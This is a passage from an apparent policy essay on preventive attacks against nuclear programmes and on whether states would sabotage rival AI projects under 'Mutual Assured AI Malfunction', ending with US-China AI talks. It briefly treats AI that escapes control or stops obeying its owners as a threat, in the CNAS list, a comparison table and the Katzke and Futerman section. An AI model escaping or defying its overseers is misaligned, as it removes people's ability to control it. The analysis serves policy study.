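### Attacks considered and attacks made

Governments seriously considered an open attack in eight of these contests and carried one out in four of them. The targets were Iraq (twice), Syria and Iran. None had nuclear weapons, and none looked able to do the attacker grave harm. Iran had lost much of its air defence and its strongest ally before it was attacked in June 2025, but its closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 shows that such a judgment can be badly wrong. In the four contests where governments did not attack, the rival could have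 overrun western Europe, hit American bases, fought a long war in Asia or shelled Seoul. Fisher's talk of attacking Kiel would add a ninth case if he meant it.

The same imbalance appears outside these cases. Fuhrmann lists several attacks that governments considered but never made. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1967 crisis. In the 1970s the Soviet Union saw what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help it attack one of South Africa's main plants. Indian leaders considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta three times in the 1980s. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared international condemnation.

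Some of these governments may only have wanted to frighten their rival. According to Perkovich (2026), a Soviet writer with KGB connections wrote in a London newspaper in September 1969 that Soviet weapons were aimed at China's nuclear plants, then added that Moscow showed no noticeable preparations for war.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009) was the first statistical study of when states attack nuclear programmes. They collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor of such cases. In the 2010 journal version, its coefficient was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three standard errors from zero is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95 percent confidence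 interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. FORRT's entry on the paper in its online atlas of replications reports that a later team got the same numbers from the original data and code. That confirms the calculation, but it doesn't test whether Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases correctly.

Their study contradicts the eight cases on one important point. It found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of condemnation deterred states from attacking, and that states accept serious consequences when the threat seems grave enough. This may be partly because most of the attacks in their data took place during wars. When Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, for example, Iran was already fighting back as hard as it could. The data also include attacks that leaders only considered, such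 as the one Clinton planned in 1994, which fear for Seoul helped stop. The threat of retaliation may therefore do less to keep leaders from considering an attack than to keep them from carrying one out in peacetime. The evidence for this is thin because there have been so few peacetime attacks.

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their earlier results to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack less likely than the news suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly. Only two peacetime strikes had occurred since 1941, and each had followed several wars between the countries involved. The forecast failed when Israel attacked in 2025, but the two countries had fired on each other directly in 2024, so the rule that such strikes follow direct conflict held up fairly well.

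### Waiting until the programme looks close

A history of conflict changes slowly, so it cannot explain why an attack comes in one year and not another. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this timing. In the model, a state works on a bomb in two stages, and its rival sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached. The rival would attack at once if it knew that the second stage had begun. If it learns nothing, it has to decide how long to wait.

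Suppose each stage has a one-in-five chance of success each year. By Bas and Coe's formula, every silent year adds 0.2 to the odds that an unfinished programme has reached the second stage. The odds are 0.2 to 1, or about 17 percent, after one silent year, even after five, and two to one after ten. A government that attacks after five silent years will therefore find the programme still in its first stage half the time. Bas and Coe call such an attack a mistaken war. The United States invaded Iraq after inspectors had been away for four of the previous five years. That mistake was worse than any in the model, because the model assumes the rival is always working on a bomb and Iraq was not.

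Better intelligence can raise a rival's chance of getting the bomb if the government watching it is nervous enough to attack after a single silent year. With the same one-in-five chances and no intelligence, the rival succeeds only by finishing both stages in the first year, a 4 percent chance. If the government learns the true stage half the time, the rival's chance rises to 6.7 percent, because the government waits another year when it learns that the programme is slow. The chance of a mistaken war falls from 80 percent to 67. By contrast, when a government attacks only on proof, raising its yearly chance of learning the truth from one in five to one in two cuts the rival's chance of success from 56 percent to 33.

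Bas and Coe tested the theory using intelligence estimates. They counted a programme as nearing success when the most likely range for it began four years away or less. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that, across 219 cases, the chance of a preventive attack was about 6 percent when success looked near and 1.9 percent when it looked far off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times more likely when success looked near. Sobek, Foster and Robison also link a state's progress towards the bomb to the outbreak of militarised conflict.

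The result for attacks is weaker than it looks. Those percentages imply only 4 to 13 attacks in the whole dataset, so reclassifying one or two could change the picture. Bas and Coe classified both Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 as far from success, since neither had finished a suitable reactor. The two best-known peacetime strikes therefore count against the idea that attackers wait until a rival is close to a bomb. However, Israel expected Iraq's Osirak reactor to make enough plutonium for a bomb within a year of starting up, so the test depends on whose estimate one uses. Iran in 2025 fits the theory much better, as it was weeks from having the material for a bomb.

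### How much time an attack buys

Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The delays came mainly from attacks made long before a bomb was close, when an attacker has the weakest legal case. A government that waits for better evidence, as in Bas and Coe's model, may not have a case until the programme has spread to more sites.

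In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected an attack on Iran to achieve little. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work in one place, while Iran had spread its work out and had the experts to rebuild. They also noted that an attack can deter foreign suppliers, as when France stopped helping Iraq after 1981, but Iran no longer depended much on suppliers. The strikes of 2025 did more damage to Iran's large plants than their argument suggests, but they were right about the danger of not knowing where everything is, since the most important material is now missing.

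Reiter is harsher, concluding that preventive strikes on nuclear, biological and chemical programmes "generally fail", as quoted on Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A strike that delays a bomb by two years succeeds if that delay was the aim, but not if the aim was to end the programme.

What happened during the delay mattered more than its length. Saddam used it to rebuild on a larger scale, while Assad apparently did nothing with it. Agreements also gained time, and governments wasted much of it, as they did during the North Korean freeze.

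### Pressure and agreements

Pressure worked best on states that had something to lose by defying the country applying it, as South Korea, Taiwan and Libya did but North Korea did not. Iran is a mixed case, since sanctions led it to negotiate but did not slow its uranium enrichment.

Dependence alone isn't enough, however. Pakistan relied on American aid and built a bomb anyway, because the United States put other interests first. The chip controls have a similar weakness, since American presidents have traded parts of them away.

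Four of the agreements eventually broke down: the Washington naval treaty, the ABM Treaty, the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal. Each ended when a later government openly left or stopped carrying out its side, not because of undetected cheating. Japan left the naval treaty in the 1930s, after nationalist officers had gained power. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty and stopped the oil shipments to North Korea, and Trump left the Iran deal. North Korea's secret enrichment gave Bush a reason to stop the oil, but American intelligence had found it.

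Being able to check a promise was therefore necessary in practice but never enough, as Britain had already found with the German fleet. The ABM Treaty lasted longest, at 30 years, and for most of that time neither side had much to gain from leaving it. Bas and Coe's model can't help explain this pattern because it assumes that the two states cannot make a deal.

### What fourteen contests cannot settle

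The contests are few and not independent. The United States or Israel was the incumbent in ten of the fourteen and took part in all four attacks. Israel has had a declared policy of attacking since 1981, so an apparent pattern among states may partly reflect Israeli policy. Nearly all the governments that faced an attack or a serious threat of one were authoritarian. Fuhrmann and Kreps find that authoritarian rule makes a state a more likely target, but the fourteen contests include too few democratic rivals to test this.

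The eight cases leave out states that never tried to build a weapon. A government that expects punishment may not start a programme, as Miller argued about sanctions, and the same could be true of bombing. After the strikes on Iran, the strategist Matthew Kroenig argued that leaders everywhere must now expect a confrontation with the Pentagon if they start an illegal weapons programme. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* disputes this. If Kroenig is right, the main benefit of the strikes will be programmes that never start, and if he is wrong, governments will hide their programmes better. Both effects would be hard to observe.

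Scholars also disagree about what happened in the cases they have. In January 1993 American cruise missiles hit Zaafaraniyah, an Iraqi plant for enriching uranium. Fuhrmann writes that the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's enrichment work. Bas and Coe left it out of their data, arguing that the plant was already idle and under inspectors' seal and that the United States meant to punish Iraq for defying the inspectors. They also assumed that Iraq would have built a bomb without the 1991 war, which Reiter's evidence makes doubtful. In a dataset with a dozen attacks, choices like these can determine the findings.

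Most outcomes also had several causes. Syria's civil war, the American invasion of Iraq and the uprising in Libya would each have changed that country's nuclear prospects, whatever the incumbent had done earlier.

### How AI researchers use nuclear history

Ten of the fourteen contests concern nuclear weapons, and writers on AI draw on the same history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use this history to make recommendations about AI. The works cover the early control of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with countless ordinary uses, that private companies lead its development, and that governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

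Hatz answers that most of these works don't need the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage deters any state from racing alone for AI dominance. Others look for warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the secrecy of the American bomb project, and concluded that AI developers could not count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work. Still others use history to make bold ideas respectable. Governments seriously discussed international ownership of uranium in 1946, so a proposal for international control of AI chips is harder to dismiss as absurd.

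This is a good defence of reading the history, though the sample is biased towards it. Hatz included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and draw advice from it, so writers who found the comparison useless were unlikely to appear. Earlier works in the review compared AI with the first years of the atomic age, while recent ones look to the later period of treaties and inspectors. Hatz suspects AI is developing so quickly that the most relevant part of nuclear history may change before researchers can finish studying it.

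## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

The United States has withheld chips from China, but neither country has openly attacked the other's data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one of them would do so if the other came close to dominating AI, and that this threat could keep both from seeking dominance. They call the standoff they expect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

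### The argument for mutual sabotage

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A country that had superintelligence to itself could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Some might let it subdue them without touching their nuclear weapons. Others might find hidden missiles and submarines, or stop anything fired in return, which would leave rivals with no deterrent at all.
2. The country might instead lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival whether it went well or badly.
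3. Rivals can spy on the project, and they can disable it more easily than its owner can protect it. The biggest data centres stand above ground. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. A government that understands this will expect to lose its project before it is finished, so it will not race for dominance.

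The threat would escalate in stages, from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they expect the standoff to be temporary. While it lasted, governments that wanted better AI would have a reason to accept inspections, because openness would make sabotage less likely.

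*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped. It also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, arguing that satellites would soon spot the project and China would not wait for it to succeed. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar project for AGI in 2024.

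Bertrand Russell supported preventive war against the Soviet Union, and the United States studied an attack on China's nuclear plants. Neither attack took place, so these examples show that worried people consider prevention, but not that governments carry it out.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), separates two claims within MAIM. One is a prediction that rivals would stop any country from building superintelligence alone. The other is a recommendation that the United States and China stay vulnerable to each other's sabotage and develop AI slowly together. The prediction could be right and the recommendation still bad, for instance if sabotage led to nuclear war.

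### Would AI be decisive?

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon disputes the first step. He argues that AI could undo nuclear deterrence only if it let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly everything fired in retaliation. Such an attack needs thousands of things to go right at once, and nobody can rehearse it. The rival can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find ways to deliver bombs without missiles. It can also act at random, since no intelligence can predict which route a general will pick by tossing a coin in private. Even a brilliant weapon design has to pass through factories and armed forces, where people disagree about thousands of small decisions.

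Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons still make it quite safe from invasion. He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which a weaker side can win by being willing to run the greater risk. A country that grew very rich through AI would still have to compete with nuclear-armed rivals in its willingness to take risks.

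Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no single weapon matters as much as how quickly the leader could produce new ones. This dispute closely resembles the Soviet one over American missile defence in the 1980s. Soviet designers found that they could defeat a shield for far less than it would cost to build, and Fearon relies on the same logic. He notes that Russia has since developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of American missile defences. But the Soviet Union expected to have decades to prepare, whereas a rival might have months if AI research became much faster.

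Part of the disagreement is about which abilities writers may assume AGI will have. Fearon complains that nobody can sensibly discuss policy if they can credit AGI with any ability that the laws of physics allow. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that a rival will soon hold a weapon that cancels nuclear deterrence. But he does not address the fear that the rival will lose control of what it builds, and he acknowledges that he has no considered view on AI systems that might act on their own. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that fear of either outcome is enough to provoke sabotage.

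CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) looks beyond weapons and describes five ways in which AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater capacity to produce things
- more influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- an AI that pursues the wrong aims or escapes control
- the political effects that follow from all this

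CNAS concludes that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would still need to turn AGI into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. The nearest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, which gave the United States little leverage over Berlin.

A decisive lead over a country with a well-protected nuclear arsenal therefore looks doubtful, though one over countries without such an arsenal is easier to imagine. Fearon accepts that whoever first used AGI on the battlefield might be able to seize territory that was not vital to a nuclear-armed opponent. But a state's decision to strike would depend on whether its leaders believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, even if they were mistaken.

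### Could a rival see the moment coming?

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves. They argue that disruption would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival country were designing the next generation. They expect the path from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would give other governments time to act.

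*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this about the latest point at which anyone could react. The institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for a treaty whose members would bomb a rogue data centre, so the objection doesn't come from reluctance to use force. Abecassis worries that a country could turn ordinary automated programming into a decisive advantage too fast for others to respond. Iran was in a similar position by 2025, when it had done most of the enrichment work and needed only weeks more to produce bomb material. Rendall and colleagues think the first stages of self-improvement may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. A country could cross the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify a war.

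An earlier red line has problems too. Training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict how good a new model will be at a particular task, and they keep improving models after training, so even a foreign intelligence agency with spies inside the company might not know when a model would cross the line. Abecassis also finds the argument for MAIM circular, because the threat is supposed to push governments into accepting inspections, but without inspections a rival would not know when to carry it out.

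Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can work without exact red lines. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the United States would be responding to an attack on itself. Under MAIM, the government making the threat would have to strike first, in response to research. Delaney makes a better argument that a government could begin with small acts of sabotage to show its rival what it would not tolerate.

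*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, compares MAIM against seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of the comparison irrelevant because, unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM depends on acting early rather than on retaliation.

| Nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
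| A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress comes in steps, with no clear point at which to respond | Fully automated research is one clear point, and vaguer threats also deter |
| Radars and satellites see missiles coming | Developers could hide work, and outsiders could misjudge it | Inspections would reduce the uncertainty |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attacks that use AI may be hard to trace | Sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it |
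| The victim can still hit back | Nobody knows whether this would hold | MAIM does not depend on hitting back |
| Retaliation would almost certainly succeed | Companies could rebuild or move their work | Large data centres and chip supplies are easy to disrupt |
| Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI could escape control | This gives other countries another reason to intervene |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few officials think this way yet | Attitudes will change as officials grasp the stakes |

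History gives the sceptics some support, since the British Admiralty misjudged German shipbuilding in 1909 and American analysts misjudged the Soviet bomb. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American AI research fairly well because security at American companies is weak, but he notes that following a technology is much easier than predicting its effects. He adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley.

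The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of ambiguity would be more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments would be guessing at one another's progress. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is the problem, because it leads companies to cut corners and because a government that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. Powell's work on the commitment problem supports Brundage's view if the shift in power is large, since a fast shift leaves no time for the concessions that could prevent a war. Kreps could still be right if AGI changes the balance of power only a little, because openness would then reassure governments.

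### Would the damage last?

Hendrycks and his co-authors offer Stuxnet as a model for covert sabotage. Abecassis points out that it probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and Iran replaced them within months. An AI programme may recover even more easily. Developers save copies of their models during training, so if someone spoiled a training run, they would lose only the progress since the last good copy. The weights of a finished model can be stored on many machines in many places.

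Physical attacks would face a similar difficulty. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of three RAND researchers who had criticised MAIM, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Israel had to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria. American AI is more like Iran's nuclear programme as Fuhrmann and Kreps described it in 2012, because it has many sites and plenty of experts who could rebuild them.

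Chips are harder to replace than models. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the best developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of new chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney had already pointed out that companies might spread their training over many sites. That would take time and money, though, and Delaney himself counts the delay as a gain for the attacker.

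Abecassis has taken part in simulations in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles stopped AI development altogether, though he admits that the sample is small.

A delay could still be very valuable. The best Chinese open models are only months behind the best American ones, so a follower that set the leader back by six months while protecting its own work might catch up. Mueller warns in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a losing state might welcome an exchange of attacks, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. But the United States has several times China's computing power and would have every reason to retaliate in kind. Mutual sabotage might change which country was ahead without stopping the race.

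The follower also has an easier option, which is to steal its rival's work. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get to AGI first and concentrate on espionage, because it expects to put the technology to better use. Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. Stalin's government did something similar when it used Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb. A government that hopes to copy a rival's work has a reason not to destroy the rival's laboratory.

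Abecassis would apply the threat much earlier, to the factories that make advanced chips or to any large concentration of those chips. Foreign governments could watch for these, and a country without them could not build the most advanced AI. The Acheson-Lilienthal report similarly proposed in 1946 that any dangerous atomic plant in national hands should count as a violation, whatever its owner intended. Abecassis's proposal would sacrifice, or at least delay, many of AI's benefits.

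### Would anyone attack a nuclear power?

In the cases from 1904 to 2026, no government openly attacked a nuclear-armed rival to stop its programme. The Soviet Union threatened China with such an attack in 1969 but held back. Wildeford and Delaney observe that even a cyberattack might be dangerous. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

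Whether an attack is worth the risk of nuclear war depends on how much it would achieve and how much the attacker fears domination by its rival. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being dominated if it does nothing, and that an attack would cut this to 30 percent. Suppose it also considers nuclear war three times as bad as domination. The attack then makes sense only if it adds less than 20 ÷ 3, or about 7 percentage points, to the risk of nuclear war. If the attack would merely delay the rival and cut the chance of domination by 5 points, the limit falls below 2 points. A government that considered domination as bad as nuclear war would accept up to 20 points of added risk in the first case.

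Hidden sabotage carries less risk, but Mueller argues that an attack a government can plausibly deny may be too small to change much, and that nobody could anonymously launch one big enough to cripple American AI.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could plainly see a rival's AIs rapidly improving themselves.

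A war that began over something else could make an attack more likely. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall's group warns that an AI race could help turn a crisis over the island into a war. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun there. In September 1964, American officials similarly agreed to reconsider attacking China's nuclear plants if war broke out for another reason.

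During the war with Iran in 2026, Iranian strikes disabled Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain for months. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli attack, not trying to stop an AI programme. The strikes support one part of the case for MAIM, since they show that a country much weaker than China can disable large commercial data centres and that repairs are slow.

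Iran's attacks on sites in two Gulf countries are poor evidence that a government would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme. Iran was already fighting for its survival, neither Gulf country had nuclear weapons, and the buildings were far from American soil. Iraq's bombing of Iran's unfinished Bushehr reactor in the 1980s, when the two countries were already at war, is a closer parallel than the raid on Osirak. Mueller pointed out in 2025 that AI sites might become targets in wars that had nothing to do with AI.

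### Would the threat prevent a race?

Even if sabotage would work, the threat of it might not deter a rival. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a country may as well try. Abecassis argues that the threat of delay alone is weak against a government that hopes for permanent security, so the threat would have to extend to things other than AI. Such threats are much more likely to lead to a wider war.

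The Begin doctrine, Israel's promise to stop its enemies from getting weapons of mass destruction, gives some idea of how such a threat works. It may have deterred some governments from starting a weapons programme, but Iraq, Syria and Iran went ahead despite it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. They argue that such a government would have to spend heavily on protecting its work, which would slow it down, and that if it refused to talk and kept building after several warnings, others would know what it intended. They also reject the charge that MAIM is coercive, arguing that the coercion lies in one country's bid for total power and that sabotage is self-defence. They compare their proposal to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that comparison gives it little support, because inspectors lost track of Iran's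 uranium after the first attacks and a much worse war followed. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Delaney has put rough numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader. They are one researcher's guesses, but they make it easier to see what the argument requires:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
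| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | about 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

If Delaney's estimate for every step is ten points too high, the total falls to 15 percent, and if every estimate is ten points too low, it rises to 39 percent. His estimates also imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks effectively. He includes cyberattacks in this, and thinks missile strikes are much less likely. Even so, there is a 17 percent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, which MAIM is meant to prevent, compared with a 25 percent chance of the outcome it is meant to produce.

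Supporters of MAIM hope to improve those odds by keeping both countries vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite the ABM Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. They want governments to avoid fortifying AI projects and to build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not kill people in cities. Mueller notes that a government trying to prevent attacks might instead build them near civilians, since an attack there looks more likely to escalate and is therefore easier to deter.

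Delaney adds that people who want MAIM to work should not press for the tightest possible computer security, because rivals need to be able to see what an AI programme is doing. Following this advice would conflict with another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for guarding model weights against terrorists. Security gaps left for Chinese intelligence would be open to others too.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare for adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win or slow the AI race. This would make sabotage less tempting. But it would also remove the mutual vulnerability on which MAIM depends, and a rival that already feared an American breakthrough might see the new defences as preparation for one.

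### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war over AGI. They judge the probability low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI answers the question of whether the race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide, any of which might frighten a rival's leaders if they believed it:

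- military and cyber power that others could not resist
- defences that made a country safe from nuclear attack
- explosive economic growth
- the means to manipulate another country's politics

By Powell's reasoning, such a belief would justify a war only if leaders expected a large, fast shift in power, thought a strike now could prevent it, and thought they could not catch up later. A Chinese leader who expected explosive American growth but thought China would have the same technology within six months would have little reason to attack.

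Import AI describes a trap for anyone who advises governments. Officials who understand how powerful AI could become may handle it better, but they may also become readier to use force. In Rendall and colleagues' view, scepticism about superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely but also makes governments careless about losing control of AI.

Burdette and Demelash's most surprising finding is that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This may be partly because a state with a monopoly would already have whatever advantages AGI brings, while its target would not. The nuclear record fits this quite well, since the attackers of Iraq, Syria and Iran had nuclear weapons and their targets did not. The exception is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. The United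 States had few bombs then, and the Red Army could have overrun western Europe.

If that finding is right, the more dangerous moment might come after an American breakthrough, when the United States decides whether to let China catch up. Much of the discussion of MAIM has these roles reversed, usually with China attacking to stop the breakthrough. CNAS divides the race into four phases: neither country has AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. It recommends that American officials run an exercise to work out when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. It also advises Washington to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China builds it first.

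Robert Johnson did this kind of work on the Chinese bomb in 1963 and 1964, and his studies gave President Lyndon Johnson reasons to wait. A similar exercise on AGI might reach a more alarming conclusion, and Chinese officials who heard about it would have to wonder whether it was only a study or a plan to attack.

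## Agreeing to limit AI, or living with a rival's lead

A government that decides against attacking a rival's AI programme can try to agree limits with the rival, or it can let the programme continue and prepare for the result. The United States and China began talking about AI again in 2026. They have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has agreed to build less.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

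Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks, as CNAS notes. Officials from the two countries had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. The two sides held the first session of the new dialogue in September. The Chinese commerce ministry counts the dialogue as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Yicai's report of a ministry press conference (2026).

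Trump then received Xi at the White House. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Trump wrote that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But hours later Xi stood beside him and said their countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

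The two governments announced that incident channel at the end of the visit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The Chinese announcement still used "AI", as the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. More importantly, neither announcement defines an incident. By mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

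The closest precedent is a September 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. It limited no weapons, but eight months later the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences. They had been negotiating those limits since 1969, however, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on AI.

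Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he said the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but mentions no military pledge.

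States give up little by making a pledge like this, and it is almost impossible to check whether they keep it. A foreign government can't tell whether an officer studied a list of targets before approving it. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in November 2024, affirming that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

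The talks also depend on the rest of the US-China relationship. Xi wants looser chip controls, and Washington tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend AI talks in the same way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

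### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who holds the two beliefs that lead people to favour an American race for superintelligence should oppose that race. One belief is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. A reader can accept this case for restraint without sharing Katzke and Futerman's fears about AI.

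If both beliefs are true, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its existence and may attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but those who argue for racing assume that it does. The United States might try to keep the project secret, but a project of the necessary size is unlikely to stay secret. Or the rival might believe it could still win, in which case the race is close and the United States can't count on victory.

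Their argument about losing control is similar. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it stopped obeying. Superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for anyone to match, and that is also when developers would have the most trouble controlling it. Even if developers kept control, the few people directing the system would hold more power at home than the American constitution could contain. A hurried, secret project would make that worse.

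The argument about war is weaker today than it looks. Chinese companies are months behind American ones, so Chinese leaders may well believe they can still win, which gives them less reason to attack. But a close race also tempts companies to skip safety work, which strengthens the argument about control.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also won't persuade people who reject its premises. Fearon, for example, doubts that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, the race is less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman fear, though there is also less to gain by winning it.

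### When holding back is the better choice

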